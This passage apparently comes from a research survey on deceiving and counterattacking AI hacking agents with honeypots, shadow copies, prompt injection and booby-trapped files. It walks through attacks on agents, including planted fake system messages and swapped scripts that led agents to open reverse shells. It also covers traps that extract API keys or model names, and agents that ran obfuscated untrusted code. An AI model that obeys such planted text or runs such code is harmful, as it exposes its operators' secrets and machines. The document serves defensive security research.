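CHeaT plants its texts before an attack starts and does not change them during it. An agent that doubts a planted password can try it, find that it opens nothing and go back to looking for a real weakness. Three systems from 2026 give the agent more to find when it checks. AgentSnare makes up a computer while the agent explores it, and AgentTrap answers attempted attacks with increasingly encouraging false results. Roh and colleagues' Gingerbread House moves the agent to a copy of the application where its exploits really work.

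### CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) turns 40 publicly known flaws in free web applications, all rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity, into tasks for hacking agents. A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The tests of AgentSnare and the Gingerbread House both use the CVE-Bench tasks.

Each task runs a vulnerable application in a container, an isolated software environment. An agent succeeds if it achieves any of eight goals, such as reading a protected file, changing the database or logging in as the administrator. A grading program inside the container checks whether the agent achieved a goal, so an agent can't succeed by merely claiming to have broken in. The agent gets a description of the flaw in the "one-day" version of a task, but has to find the flaw itself in the "zero-day" version.

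In early 2025, the best agents that Zhu and colleagues tested exploited 13% of the flaws in a benchmark, even with a description of each flaw and five attempts. A year later, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026). Newer versions of the benchmark fixed faults in the original grading, but those faults are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

### AgentSnare: a computer made up on demand

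AgentSnare places a trail of clues on the real website that leads to a fake computer. A small program in front of the website adds the clues to its responses, for example in hidden page comments and the file that lists pages search engines should skip. The clues point to an SSH maintenance login that needs no password. The program doesn't change how the website handles requests, so the site's real flaw stays reachable.

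The fake computer contains very little at first. Suppose an agent attacking the freight company logs in and opens a settings file that doesn't exist yet. A small language model, the *constructor*, receives the request, the session history and a ledger of the facts already established about the machine. It writes the file, which might contain the address of an internal database and the password for an account there. It also lists the new facts the file implies, such as that the database exists.

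An ordinary program, the *virtual kernel*, then checks that the constructor's output suits the command, agrees with the ledger and contains no real secrets. If the output passes, the kernel adds the new facts to the ledger and shows the agent the file. Otherwise, the agent gets an error message and the ledger stays unchanged. The kernel also keeps a map of what the agent could plausibly discover next, so a settings file can lead to a database but not to an unrelated way of gaining administrator access.

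If the agent opens the file again, the kernel responds without calling the model, so the password is the same as before. If the agent deletes the file, it stays deleted. HoneyGPT tried to achieve the same consistency by giving its model a record of earlier changes, whereas AgentSnare enforces it with ordinary code.

Wang and colleagues trained the constructor to keep an attacker exploring the decoy. They had one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash play the attacker and another propose three possible replies to each of the attacker's commands. For each reply, the simulated attacker produced four possible next moves. The researchers kept the reply that most often led the attacker to continue exploring, and repeated the process from there. This gave them 24,807 examples, which they used to train Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics card.

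### Delay, Divert and Defuse

It is hard to tell how a decoy affected an attack just from whether the attack succeeded, so Wang and colleagues define three further measures. Delay is the share of the agent's tool calls (commands that its harness runs) that go to the decoy. Divert is the same share among only the calls made after the agent's first action on the decoy. Defuse is the share of the agent's claims to have completed the task that rest on evidence from the decoy.

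Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls against the freight company. The first five go to the real website, and the sixth logs in to the fake computer. Of the other 14, nine go to the fake computer, four go to the website and one processes a file on the attacker's own machine. The agent claims success four times, and three of the claims rest on files from the fake computer. Then

$$\text{Delay}=\frac{10}{20}=50\%,\qquad \text{Divert}=\frac{9}{14}\approx 64\%,\qquad \text{Defuse}=\frac{3}{4}=75\%$$

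The freight company could still have lost its customer list in this run, because the fourth claim may be true. An attack can therefore succeed even when scores on these measures are high.

### AgentSnare's results

The main test used 15 randomly chosen CVE-Bench tasks. A recent version of PentestGPT attacked each task three times with each of four models, with up to 200 tool calls per run. The table counts a model-task pair as exploited if any of the three runs succeeded. HoneyLLMd is a honeypot that tracks an attack's progress and uses GPT-5.4-mini to write its replies.

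| Defence | Delay | Divert | Defuse | Pairings exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 19.9% | 28.9% | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 34.3% | 71.4% | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 57.2% | 89.5% | 0 of 60 |

The same clues led to all three decoys, so the differences in their results come from what happened after the agent logged in. In a separate test, fixed planted texts left all 29 pairings exploitable. AgentSnare also prevented every exploit by an agent built to look for honeypots.

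Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3 account for 24 of the 29 successful attacks without a defense. GPT-5.4 and MiniMax M3 account for only five, so their lack of successes against AgentSnare is weaker evidence that it works.

Lost time probably doesn't explain the whole result. Claude exploited 13 of the 15 tasks without a defence and none with AgentSnare, although more than half of its calls still went somewhere other than the decoy. False success may also have contributed, since 242 of its 263 claims of success rested on decoy evidence. An agent that seems to have found what it wanted has less reason to keep attacking the real website. But the agents averaged about four claims per run, so they didn't just stop after the first. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of false success from that of lost time.

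A smaller test suggests that consistency matters more than the size of the decoy's model. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash exploited six of the 15 tasks without a defence. It still exploited four when GPT-6 Luna wrote the decoy's replies one at a time without the kernel, but only one when the kernel was added. It exploited three when the kernel was paired with an untrained Qwen3-4B, and none when it was paired with the trained version. The results differ by only a few tasks, so a repeat could easily change the order of the middle ones.

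### AgentTrap: encouragement in stages

*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) describes a lighter design with a much smaller effect. The design adds fake addresses to a web application. Ordinary visitors have no reason to request these addresses, but an agent searching for openings will find them. When an agent attacks one, a language model writes a reply that fits the earlier exchange and the current state of the real application. The first replies hint only slightly at a flaw, and the hints get stronger if the agent continues with more targeted attacks.

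In the last stage, the decoy counterattacks by replying that privileged access requires an API key, the secret code that a program uses to identify itself to a paid service. An agent that accepts this may find the key used to access its own model on its operator's machine and send it to the defender.

The researchers tested eight agents, each with two models and three runs per model. The target had one real SQL injection flaw at a separate address. The agents exploited it in 46 of 48 runs (95.8%) without a defence, 44 with a fixed deceptive reply, and 38 (79.2%) with AgentTrap. Agents disclosed an API key in nine of the AgentTrap runs.

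All nine keys came from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, which also account for six of the eight lost attacks. AgentTrap made almost no difference to the other six agents, which succeeded in 35 of 36 runs without a defence and 33 of 36 with it. The totals also imply that at least two runs both surrendered a key and exploited the real flaw, so giving up a key didn't always end the attack.

The effect was probably small partly because the target was too easy. Nearly every agent could exploit the real flaw, which stayed open beside the trap, so spending time on the trap did little to hinder them. AgentSnare's agents had harder targets and a limit of 200 calls. In three of the agents, the Claude models also recognised the trap's request for a key as an attempt to steal credentials and refused. Another agent, Strix, runs its hacking tools in a sandbox that can't reach the key, so it would have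 been safe even if its model had been fooled.

Each setup had only three runs, so the detailed results are unreliable. PentestGPT with Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded twice without a defence, twice against AgentTrap and never against the fixed reply, but this doesn't show that the fixed reply is the better defence.

### The Gingerbread House

AgentSnare and AgentTrap protect an application only while the agent prefers the bait. The Gingerbread House removes the choice by sending a confirmed attacker's requests to a shadow copy.

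Roh and colleagues begin with the application's source code, which its owner can read but an attacker often can't. One Claude Opus 4.8 agent studies the code and lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely. At the freight company, one such place might be a shipment search that puts users' text straight into a database query. A second Opus agent uses the list to design decoy pages, fake addresses and honeytokens. Automatic checks reject any decoy whose address already exists on the real site.

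During an attack, a router with fixed rules assigns each client one of three labels:

- A client starts as *normal*, and its requests go to the real application.
- It becomes *suspect* if it sends text typical of an attack, or gets five "not found" errors within 20 requests. Its requests still go to the real application.
- It becomes *confirmed* if it opens a decoy, uses a honeytoken or attacks one of the places on the list. The router sends that request and all later ones to the shadow copy.

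A client can't move back to an earlier label. The shadow copy has its own storage and its own fake secret.

The team tested the design with Opus 4.8 as the attacker and then with ARTEX running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also built 20 new tasks that share no flaws or applications with CVE-Bench. All the attacks were zero-day. The table shows how often the attacker compromised the real application. The extended version adds stricter routing rules and a model that plants new lures during the attack.

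| Attacker and tasks | No defence | Fixed plan | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| ARTEX, new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The Opus result may overstate how well the defence works, because the researchers developed the design on those tasks and the model that planned the lures had notes on how this attacker behaved. ARTEX's results on the new tasks are better evidence that the design works more widely.

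The fixed plan's zero out of 40 includes nine invalid runs, so the valid result is zero out of 31. One application never started, the setup failed on another, and in seven runs ARTEX broke the test's rules by using a web tool. None of those seven compromised the real application, so excluding them doesn't hide any failures.

The most informative runs are on the 30 tasks, across both sets, that ARTEX had compromised without a defence and that had a valid run with the fixed plan. If ARTEX had a probability $p$ of beating the defence on each task, and the tasks were independent, the chance of seeing no successes would be

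$$(1-p)^{30}$$

This falls to 2.5% when $p$ is 11.6%, the upper end of Roh and colleagues' 95% interval. The ARTEX runs were not fully independent, because they all shared one installation whose memory carried over between tasks. The fall in compromises remained significant when the researchers excluded tasks where ARTEX had seen records of the same flaw.

### Exploits that worked on the wrong copy

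With the fixed plan, ARTEX broke into the shadow copy on 14 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. In the extended version it did so on 21 and 14, close to its 20 and 15 successes against undefended applications. The defence therefore diverted many working exploits. But each task was run only once, which isn't enough to show that exploitation was as likely with deception as without it.

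The router usually acted quickly. With the fixed plan, it confirmed ARTEX as an attacker after a median of six requests and 27 seconds on CVE-Bench, and five requests and 20 seconds on the new tasks. But the planning agent had identified the vulnerable code in only 22 of 39 CVE-Bench plans. ARTEX had compromised six of the 17 missed tasks when there was no defence, and the router confirmed it on those six because ARTEX tried something else first. In one case, ARTEX sent 31,409 requests to an upload address that didn't exist before it opened a decoy. An agent that went straight to a flaw missing from the plan could have broken in before the router moved it.

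A planted secret turned up in ARTEX's results in 55 runs. ARTEX reported it as genuine in 30 of them and questioned it in seven, and in the other 18 the secret appeared only in raw output. Its doubts came from checking for consistency. It questioned one fake debugging page because the page returned the same secret for every request, even for a closed port. In another run, it concluded that an administrator password was a decoy because the login failed, but then reported a planted key from the same file as real.

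### Language models as the whole decoy

Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyval*, tested a simpler adaptive decoy, in which a language model receives a description of a web service and writes all of the service's replies. They used 16 services and five inexpensive models. The attackers were Claude Code, Gemini CLI and a basic agent that ran on either of two models. The researchers told the attackers that the service might be a honeypot and to leave if they detected one.

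The model-driven honeypots received 78.5 requests per attack on average, compared with 30.7 for honeypots that followed fixed rules. Agents identified the fixed-rule honeypots most of the time but the model-driven ones only 24% of the time. Some of those identifications are weak evidence of detection, because in one test Gemini CLI reported a honeypot in 33% of its attacks on an imitation and in 26% of its attacks on real services.

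Slow replies were the main weakness. The five models typically took 3 to 14 seconds to respond, and agents often cited the delay as evidence of a honeypot. DiffusionGemma, a different kind of model, reduced the delay to 0.6 seconds. AgentSnare needs about 0.16 seconds per command, partly because its kernel answers repeated requests.

The researchers also gave the honeypots' model two more aggressive instructions. One was to try prompt injection if the visitor seemed to be an AI agent, and to get the agent to reveal who was behind it. The other was to assure attackers that the service was completely secure.

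| | Plain imitation | Prompt injection | Claim of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per attack | 78.5 | 49.1 | 101.9 |
| Agents that detected the honeypot | 24% | 50% | 45% |
| Ordinary functions that worked | 84% | 62% | 84% |

The prompt injections often failed and exposed the honeypot. They also spoiled replies to harmless requests, because the models couldn't reliably tell who was asking. When Gemini 3 Flash ran the honeypot with this instruction, only 23% of its ordinary functions worked and attacks lasted about 11 requests. The API key request may have hurt AgentTrap in a similar way, since it gave agents a reason to doubt everything that came before it.

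Agents sent more requests on average when they saw the claim of security, whereas a similar statement in CHeaT's tests led one agent to report that it had found no vulnerabilities. The extra requests would be useful to a defender who wants to study an attacker, but not to one who wants the attacker to leave. *Honeyval* can't show which setting protects a system best because there was no real target alongside the honeypot.

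### Running costs

A decoy that calls a language model for every reply can become expensive for its owner. In Vero and colleagues' tests, the attackers cost 3.5 times as much to run as the honeypots on average. But an agent using Gemini 3 Flash cost only about a quarter as much as a honeypot using Claude Haiku 4.5, so an attacker with a cheap model could run up the defender's bill.

Wang and colleagues estimate that using a commercial frontier model in place of AgentSnare would cost \$0.72 to \$3.61 per attack, or \$81 to \$485 an hour with 32 simultaneous attacks. Their small model avoids those charges, though its owner still pays for the graphics card and electricity.

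The Gingerbread House does most of its work before an attack. Planning took a median of 7 to 16 minutes and cost \$2.00 to \$2.40 per application, and the fixed plan makes no model calls during an attack. An extended version uses a live model, which added nearly \$2 per attack without a statistically significant improvement. Every protected application also needs a second copy running beside it, which could easily cost a company with large systems more than the planning.

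### The missing comparison with blocking

Once the router has confirmed an attacker, it could refuse all further requests from that client. Roh and colleagues didn't test this, and they say their results don't show an advantage over blocking. Blocking would probably have protected the real application about as well in these tests, because the same rules would have triggered it at the same moment. AgentSnare's tests also didn't include blocking a client when it logged in to the fake computer.

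The argument for deceiving an agent instead of blocking it is that a blocked agent can detect the block and return from another address. On the new tasks, ARTEX kept attacking for a median of nearly 25 minutes after the router confirmed the attack, which was almost its whole time limit. The defender could use that time to record the agent's methods and repair the flaw. An experiment that let blocked agents change address and try again would show how much deception improves on blocking.

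### Recognising the same client again

Shadow copies also depend on the router identifying which requests come from the same attacker. This was easy in the experiments because only the attacker used its entrance to the application. A router in real use would have to rely on something like a network address or a login session, and it would treat an attacker who changed these as a new, normal client.

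Part of the defence would still work against an attacker who changes address. The router sends even a new client's first request to the shadow copy if it contains a recognisable attack and targets a place on the planning agent's list. The danger is greatest when the flaw is missing from the list, as it was in 17 of the 39 CVE-Bench plans, because protection then depends on the attacker having already touched a lure under the same identity.

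AgentSnare doesn't have this problem, because the agent chooses to go to the fake computer and the real website responds to every client in the same way. However, an agent that ignores the clues can still exploit the flaw. An owner could combine the designs by treating a login to the fake computer as proof of an attack and sending that client's web requests to a shadow copy, but none of these studies tested that.

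## Running code on the attacker's own machine

AgentSnare and the Gingerbread House take effect only on the defender's machines. A defender who gets a program to run on the agent's own machine has a *foothold*, meaning they can run commands on the computer attacking them.

A defender can get a foothold on the attacker's machine by persuading the model to run a command, as Mantis does when it presents the command as the last step of a break-in. Another way is to exploit flaws in the software around the model and the agent's habit of opening whatever it finds, without giving the model any instructions. Training a model to ignore untrusted instructions may stop the first method, but it won't fix a tool that runs code hidden in a downloaded file.

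### Persuading the model

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning attacked CAI, an open-source AI penetration tester from Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics. They pointed the agent at a web server they controlled. The server first gave an ordinary reply, but the page contained a note, styled as a system message, that announced a security flaw and included an encoded command for exploiting it. The agent reported that it had found a vulnerability, decoded the command and saw that it would open a connection back to the server. Less than 20 seconds after first contacting the server, it prepared to run the command anyway.

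The agent had some reason to run the planted command. Penetration testers use such commands routinely, and CAI's instructions were to exploit flaws automatically where possible. The agent took the command as evidence of a flaw, so it was acting on a false belief as well as following the page's instructions.

The researchers wrote 14 versions of the attack, which differed mainly in how they disguised the command, and tried each one ten times. Of the 140 attempts, 128 (91%) worked. The most direct versions worked every time, and the one that hid the command in a comment worked seven times out of ten.

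CAI already had a guardrail, a label around each server reply that told the model to treat the contents as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning think the label backfired by making the contents look approved, although they report no comparison without it. They then built four layers of protection:

- a container in which the agent's commands run, isolated from the rest of the computer
- a filter that checks web replies before the model reads them
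- a block on saving scripts that contain disguised commands
- further checks on the agent's input and output, some of them by an AI model

With these guardrails in place, none of 140 attempts succeeded, and the protection added only about 12 milliseconds of delay. But the filter for web replies looks for a phrase that appears in the researchers' own test pages. The result shows that the guardrails stop the attacks they were designed around, but it is much weaker evidence that they would stop attacks with new wording. The researchers call the protection fragile and expect new model capabilities to open ways around it.

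Persuasion also worked on ARTEX at least once. *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026) describes a test in which the Danish consultancy Baldur Security ran ARTEX against its own website, with GLM-5.3 as the model. The home page contained an encrypted login key and the address of a script that would supposedly decrypt it, which together looked like a developer's mistake. ARTEX fetched the script, read it and refused to run it.

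Joensen then changed the server to return an error message at the script's address, with the explanation that another script had to run directly because the key depended on precise timing. The server returned a harmless version of that second script the first eight times ARTEX requested it and a hostile version after that. The agent eventually wrote "actually let me just try the flow", and a reverse shell opened.

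The agent's caution failed because the agent could inspect only what the server sent at that moment. The defender controls the server, so it can send one file for the agent to read and a different one for it to run later. The errors also made the risky step look like ordinary troubleshooting. However, The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) notes that this was a single documented run with one model.

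### Flaws in the software around the model

NebuSec, an AI security company in San Francisco, takes the other approach with *ArtexPot*. It examined ARTEX 0.3.15 to find where data from a target enters the agent's software, then built seven honeypots based on what it found. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes the three classes of flaw the honeypots exploit.

| Class | What goes wrong | Honeypots |
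|---|---|---|
| A trusted tool fails | A standard tool for recovering source code from a website lets a hostile settings file past its safety check | 1 |
| Data contains code | The agent opens a backup or another routine file in a format that can run code | 3 |
| The agent accepts a known risk | Working credentials are available only through a supplier's program, and the agent runs it | 3 |

The middle class of techniques relies least on persuading the model. Some file formats store instructions for rebuilding a program's data, and a computer follows those instructions when it loads the file. Suppose an agent finds a backup in one of these formats on the freight company's server and loads it to look for passwords. Any code in the backup runs immediately. The model has only decided to look at a file, so refusing to run untrusted programs wouldn't prevent this.

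NebuSec tested each of the first six honeypots on unmodified copies of ARTEX, three times with each of two models, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6. NebuSec's code ran in the agent's container in 33 of 36 runs. Most successes took less than three minutes, and the fastest took 27 seconds. The seventh honeypot, which NebuSec added later, worked in all eight of its runs. A run counted as a success only if the container connected back to NebuSec and completed four test tasks, one of which was running a 1.5-megabyte program.

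NebuSec also planted eight direct prompt injections. ARTEX downloaded the material that seven of them offered but ran none of it. Another 17 probes, which tried to inject commands into the harness, also failed. ARTEX thus rejected open instructions but ran hostile code when that code was part of a normal task. Eight attempts are too few to show that direct injection never works, since an injection with a 30% success rate would still have about a 6% chance of failing all eight times.

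The 92% success rate doesn't estimate the share of ARTEX agents a defender could catch, because NebuSec chose the six scenarios after studying this particular version. NebuSec also gave the two models different tasks, so their results can't be fairly compared. It designed the seventh honeypot using what it had learned from the first 36 runs.

### Risks the agent accepts

NebuSec's last class has features of both routes, because it uses no planted order but the model still makes the decisive choice. According to NebuSec, the agent noted that the supplier's program was risky but ran it because the credentials behind it were real.

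The venture capital firm a16z crypto studied this choice more directly. Basis Desk's *a16z Crypto Traps AI Hacking Agents With Malicious Code* (2026), an AI-written news summary, describes the experiment, run in a lab with no internet connection. The researcher put a series of verification challenges between the agent and its target, and one step required running a program of unknown origin. Agents ran the program in under 10% of trials when it was easy to read, but in nearly 100% when the researcher obfuscated it (scrambled its code to make it hard to analyse). The experiment had roughly 100 trials and used models including DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash.

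a16z crypto's explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards models for completing tasks, so they take shortcuts when a task gets hard. Running a scrambled program is a much quicker way to find out what it does than taking it apart. But the low figure for readable programs may not reflect caution. An agent that can read a program may be able to work out the answer to the challenge without running it. A test could separate these explanations by making the readable program impossible to bypass.

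Coding assistants have shown a similar weakness. NVIDIA describes how the guardrails of Cursor, an AI coding tool, blocked a command planted in a bug report, but the agent then installed a malicious software package from a proposed code change. The package ran its hidden code during installation. Installing packages is a routine part of programming, as opening stolen backups is for an intruder.

### What a foothold is worth

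In ARTEX 0.3.15, the control panel, the worker agents and every command they run share one container, with full administrator rights inside it. The container also holds the operator's key for the AI model, the database password and the key that signs logins to the panel. Joensen found a similar arrangement and concluded that he could read the secrets, forge logins or shut down the panel.

The information on the attacker's machine may be more useful to a defender than control of it. A model provider can trace a key to an account and cancel the key. ARTEX's database presumably also contains the graph of machines and findings that its agents share, so a defender could learn who else is under attack and warn them. The container may also hold attack scripts, which would show which flaws the intruder knows how to exploit. Pasquini and colleagues mention BlackSea, an earlier system that gathered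 this kind of intelligence by leaving booby-trapped files on a honeypot.

Evidence of the attacker's identity can mislead, however, because some ARTEX users run their agents on stolen model keys. A defender who only wants to know which model and harness an attacker is using may not need to run code on the attacker's machine, because Pasquini and colleagues can often infer both from the agent's behaviour on a honeypot.

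Shutting down the panel would interrupt every attack run from that installation. One ARTEX operator directed agents against more than 200 organisations, so a single foothold could in principle help many of them. But the benefit could be brief, because the operator can start a new container in minutes and passwords the agent has already sent elsewhere will still work.

A trap that works within three minutes of contact leaves time to respond even in the intrusions of under three hours that the FBI describes, provided the agent finds the trap early. NebuSec designed its public honeypot only to collect basic information and disconnect, although its access would allow it to do much more. The company warns that unauthorised hacking back is illegal in many places.

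### Sandboxes without secrets

David recommends running each of an agent's tasks in a disposable sandbox that contains no secrets and has restricted network access. The model key stays outside, in the part of the harness that calls the model. The sandbox receives a command, runs it, returns the output and is then deleted.

If an agent with this arrangement loads the freight company's booby-trapped backup, the hidden code still runs, but it can reach only the files for that task and a few hacking tools. It can't read the model key or open the control panel, and it disappears when the harness deletes the sandbox.

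Network restrictions can't completely isolate the sandbox, because it has to exchange data with the target. The defender controls the target, so hidden code can send back whatever it finds through the same connection. This makes it especially important to keep secrets out of the sandbox. Praetorian, a security company, got an AI agent to run a program inside a client's sandbox. The sandbox contained the program, but Praetorian found much of what the client wanted to protect inside it, including the application's system prompts, tool definitions and server code.

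A container is also a weaker barrier than a separate computer because it shares the core of its host's operating system. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning acknowledge that a flaw in that core or in the container software could let an intruder escape. Neither NebuSec nor Joensen demonstrated such an escape from ARTEX.

ARTEX lacks other safeguards that could stop hostile code earlier. The Hacker News summarises a code review by Café Security Research, which found that ARTEX skips the approval step for every agent. ARTEX checks whether its records are within the permitted scope of an attack, but doesn't check the commands its agents run. Joensen exploited the loose scope checks without running any code. He pointed one of Baldur's subdomains to an address that every computer uses for itself, and ARTEX began preparing to scan the machine it was running on.

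A good sandbox protects the attacker better against a counterstrike than against deception. The harness must pass results out of the sandbox for the agent to learn anything, so a false password or an invented customer list still reaches the agent.

### From a test container to a real operator

NebuSec tested ARTEX with its default settings, and at least one real operator left secrets where the agent could access them. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an investigation by the security firm JFrog into an ARTEX agent running on GPT-5.4. The agent uploaded a fake AI model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The upload contained a program for stealing credentials, which ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds later and published its API key and database password.

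Because no defender caused that leak, it is useful evidence that hostile code could reach valuable secrets in a real criminal deployment as well as in NebuSec's lab. But it is only one case, and careless operators are more likely to be exposed publicly than careful ones.

A defender who runs code on an attacker's machine may learn little about the person using it. *Artex AI attack consoles* (Alum, 2026) reports that the internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 exposed ARTEX consoles, many of them on rented hosting. A foothold there gives the defender access to a rented server, but the operator's own computer may be in another country. The hosting company may have payment records, but a private defender would normally need its cooperation to see them. Other servers may belong to innocent people whose machines the attacker has taken over.

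The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gives a later count of 8,427 exposed ARTEX consoles, most of which appeared after the developer removed the code. Neither count shows how many still use the default container or hold real secrets.

NebuSec's figure also covers only one part of what has to happen in a real attack:

$$P(\text{useful foothold}) = P(\text{finds bait}) \times P(\text{runs code} \mid \text{finds bait}) \times P(\text{useful access} \mid \text{runs code})$$

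In the lab, the middle term was about 92% for the first six honeypots. If half of real agents found the bait and half of the containers held something useful, the overall chance would be 23%. Both 50% figures are invented, but no published test provides better ones. NebuSec sent ARTEX straight to the honeypots, whereas an agent on a company's network might find a real way in first.

The middle term could also fall now that the traps are public. NebuSec reported the flaw in the source-code tool to the tool's maintainer on the day it published its research, and a fix would disable that honeypot against anyone who updates. *反制AI滲透測試工具 資安團隊推開源蜜罐反駭攻擊者* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign news reports, says a NebuSec spokesperson responded to the worry that publication helps attackers by saying that secrecy isn't a lasting defence. It also quotes Guy Amir, chief executive of Vision Security,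 as saying that AI attackers grab any credentials or source code they see, without a human operator's wariness. Fixing one tool wouldn't change that habit, but a modified copy of ARTEX with separate sandboxes would make it much less dangerous to the operator.

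## Using traps to detect and identify AI intruders

An alarm from an ordinary decoy shows that something used a fake password or connected to a fake server, but not whether it was a person, a script or an AI agent. The type of intruder affects how quickly the defender has to act. In 951 lab attacks run by Tracebit, AI agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator access. Many traps work on some models and fail on others, so it helps to identify the attacking model, preferably without running code on the attacker's machine.

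### Telling agents from scripts and people

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) combined two tests. The first was a question hidden in the honeypot's replies. One version, placed in the output of a common command, described a secret command that required the name of the first US president. A language model can supply the name, unlike a script that runs a fixed list of commands. When a visitor answered, the honeypot displayed a request for a poem about the visitor's original purpose, which might reveal the operator's instructions. The secret command came first because, in trials with GPT-4o, requests for a small extra action worked more often than direct requests for the instructions.

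A curious person could also answer the question, so the second test was speed. The GPT-4o agents usually replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Speed alone can't identify an AI agent, because most ordinary bots were just as fast.

| Visitor | Answers the hidden question | Replies within 1.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Script | No | Usually |
| Person | Possibly | No |
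| AI agent | Often | Usually, in the 2024 trials |

The 1.7-second limit looks dated. It would have classed Kimi K3 as a person in a session that Pasquini and colleagues recorded for *Say Shibboleth*, where the model took about five to nine seconds over several replies. But one of those replies was a paragraph of about 60 words, written in under five seconds. A better test might compare the time taken with the amount of new text, although a person could still paste in text from a chatbot.

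A visitor that answers a hidden question also isn't necessarily hostile. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes an 11-day trial on a public website that contained invisible instructions for visiting agents to request a particular address and give their names. The site logged 48 such requests, excluding its own tests, and most of those visitors were presumably doing harmless tasks.

A honeytoken gives better evidence of intent, because the visitor has to use a password or key that it had no legitimate reason to use. It can also distinguish models from people, as with the invisible letters that Ayzenshteyn and colleagues added to web addresses. Unlike a hidden question, it contains no instruction for a wary agent to notice. Its alarm is also easy to act on, because it is a single log entry that identifies the account involved. By contrast, Tracebit reports that one ARTEX intrusion investigated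 by Google generated 240 log entries, which someone would have had to pick out from everything else happening that hour.

### Palisade's public honeypot

Reworr and Volkov work with Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. They ran a modified version of Cowrie at ten internet addresses in several countries. To attract visitors, they made it report a vulnerable version of SSH, listed it on search engines that hackers use, and gave it domain names that sounded like government defence systems.

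In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential AI agents, meaning visitors that responded to the hidden prompts. One of the eight had a median response time of 1.7 seconds, so it passed both tests. Another often took more than ten seconds, and the researchers suspect it was a person who did what the text asked. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard gives the latest available counts, from December 2025: 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed agents, which passed both tests.

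The total counts interactions, and a single address was responsible for more than 156,000 of them, so it doesn't show that one attacker in five million was an AI. The 14 potential detections can't be treated as 14 separate attackers either, because ten came from three addresses, none of which produced a confirmed agent.

With so few detections, both false positives and missed agents could matter. If the tests wrongly passed one interaction in five million, they would produce about three false confirmations. They could also have missed many agents, since nobody knows how many read the question and ignored it. Newer agents are warier, but in *Say Shibboleth*'s injection test they often replied with an empty or false name, so a trap that counts any response might still detect agents that refuse to identify themselves.

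The counts also end seven months before the release of ARTEX and cover only poorly protected SSH servers. They show that AI attackers were rare in that setting in 2025, but they are probably weak evidence of how common such attackers are now.

### Other evidence from real attackers

Few other traps have caught a probable AI attacker. A summary on daily.dev describes a web honeypot built with Beelzebub, a free tool. Within hours, it received 58 requests over 19 minutes from one exit point of Tor, a network that hides users' addresses. The visitor switched between tools, extracted fake credentials from page comments and changed strategy partway through. This behavior looks like an agent's, but it comes from only one visitor, and a skilled person with a few scripts could do much of it.

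Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a case in which a decoy supplied an attacking agent's model instead of acting as its target. Zenity, a security company, runs decoy AI services that appear to give anyone free use of a model. One attacker connected Strix, an autonomous penetration-testing agent, to a decoy and directed it at someone else's live website. Supplying the model makes an agent unusually easy to identify, because the agent's harness has to send its instructions and history to whatever model it uses.

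Other field data doesn't address the question. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports sustained attacks on decoy AI services. Some visitors did their own fingerprinting by asking the decoy's model to state its name, apparently to decide how to exploit it. Wiz reports no test of whether the visitors were themselves AI agents. The FBI and Google have documented many real intrusions with ARTEX, but their evidence comes from investigating victims and attackers' exposed control panels, not from traps.

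This leaves very little evidence from real attackers, compared with hundreds of laboratory runs in Tracebit's tests alone. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, Zenity Labs similarly complains that AI security research in general is still mostly confined to the lab. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe knowledge of attacking agents' signatures as "almost entirely lacking". They recommend that people who already run honeypots start collecting data on agents, which would be much cheaper than building new networks. They also expect an agent's signature to be harder to establish than a worm's, because an agent can vary its methods from one target to the next.

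### Getting an agent to name its model

Pasquini and colleagues designed *Say Shibboleth*'s traps to identify the model and harness behind an attack. The title comes from a biblical story in which people gave away their origin by how they pronounced a word. Each trap is a fake service that offers something valuable and requires revealing input in return.

One trap imitates a server that AI programs connect to for tools. It offers deployment keys and a database password for a group of electricity substations. To open a session, the client has to state which model it runs on, in a field that looks like a technical requirement. The server then withholds the keys until the client has written several short documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment. The server never tells the agent to abandon its task. In a direct comparison, the trap obtained the true model name in 14 of 15 runs, and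 no agent treated the request as hostile during the attack.

Agents often give a false model name first, usually that of a retired model. Twelve of the 15 tested models claimed at some point to be GPT-4o. In one session, Claude Sonnet 5 gave six old model names, which the trap rejected, before giving its own. The researchers therefore use the first answer that is correctly formatted and isn't on a list of common false names. This identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for always accepting the first answer.

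If there is no usable name, the defender can examine the writing. The classifier breaks each document into overlapping strings of two to five characters and gives more weight to the distinctive ones. Averaging the results over all the agent's documents gives a fingerprint $f$. The defender already has a similar average $T_m$ for each known model $m$, collected from simulated attacks, and chooses the model with the closest match:

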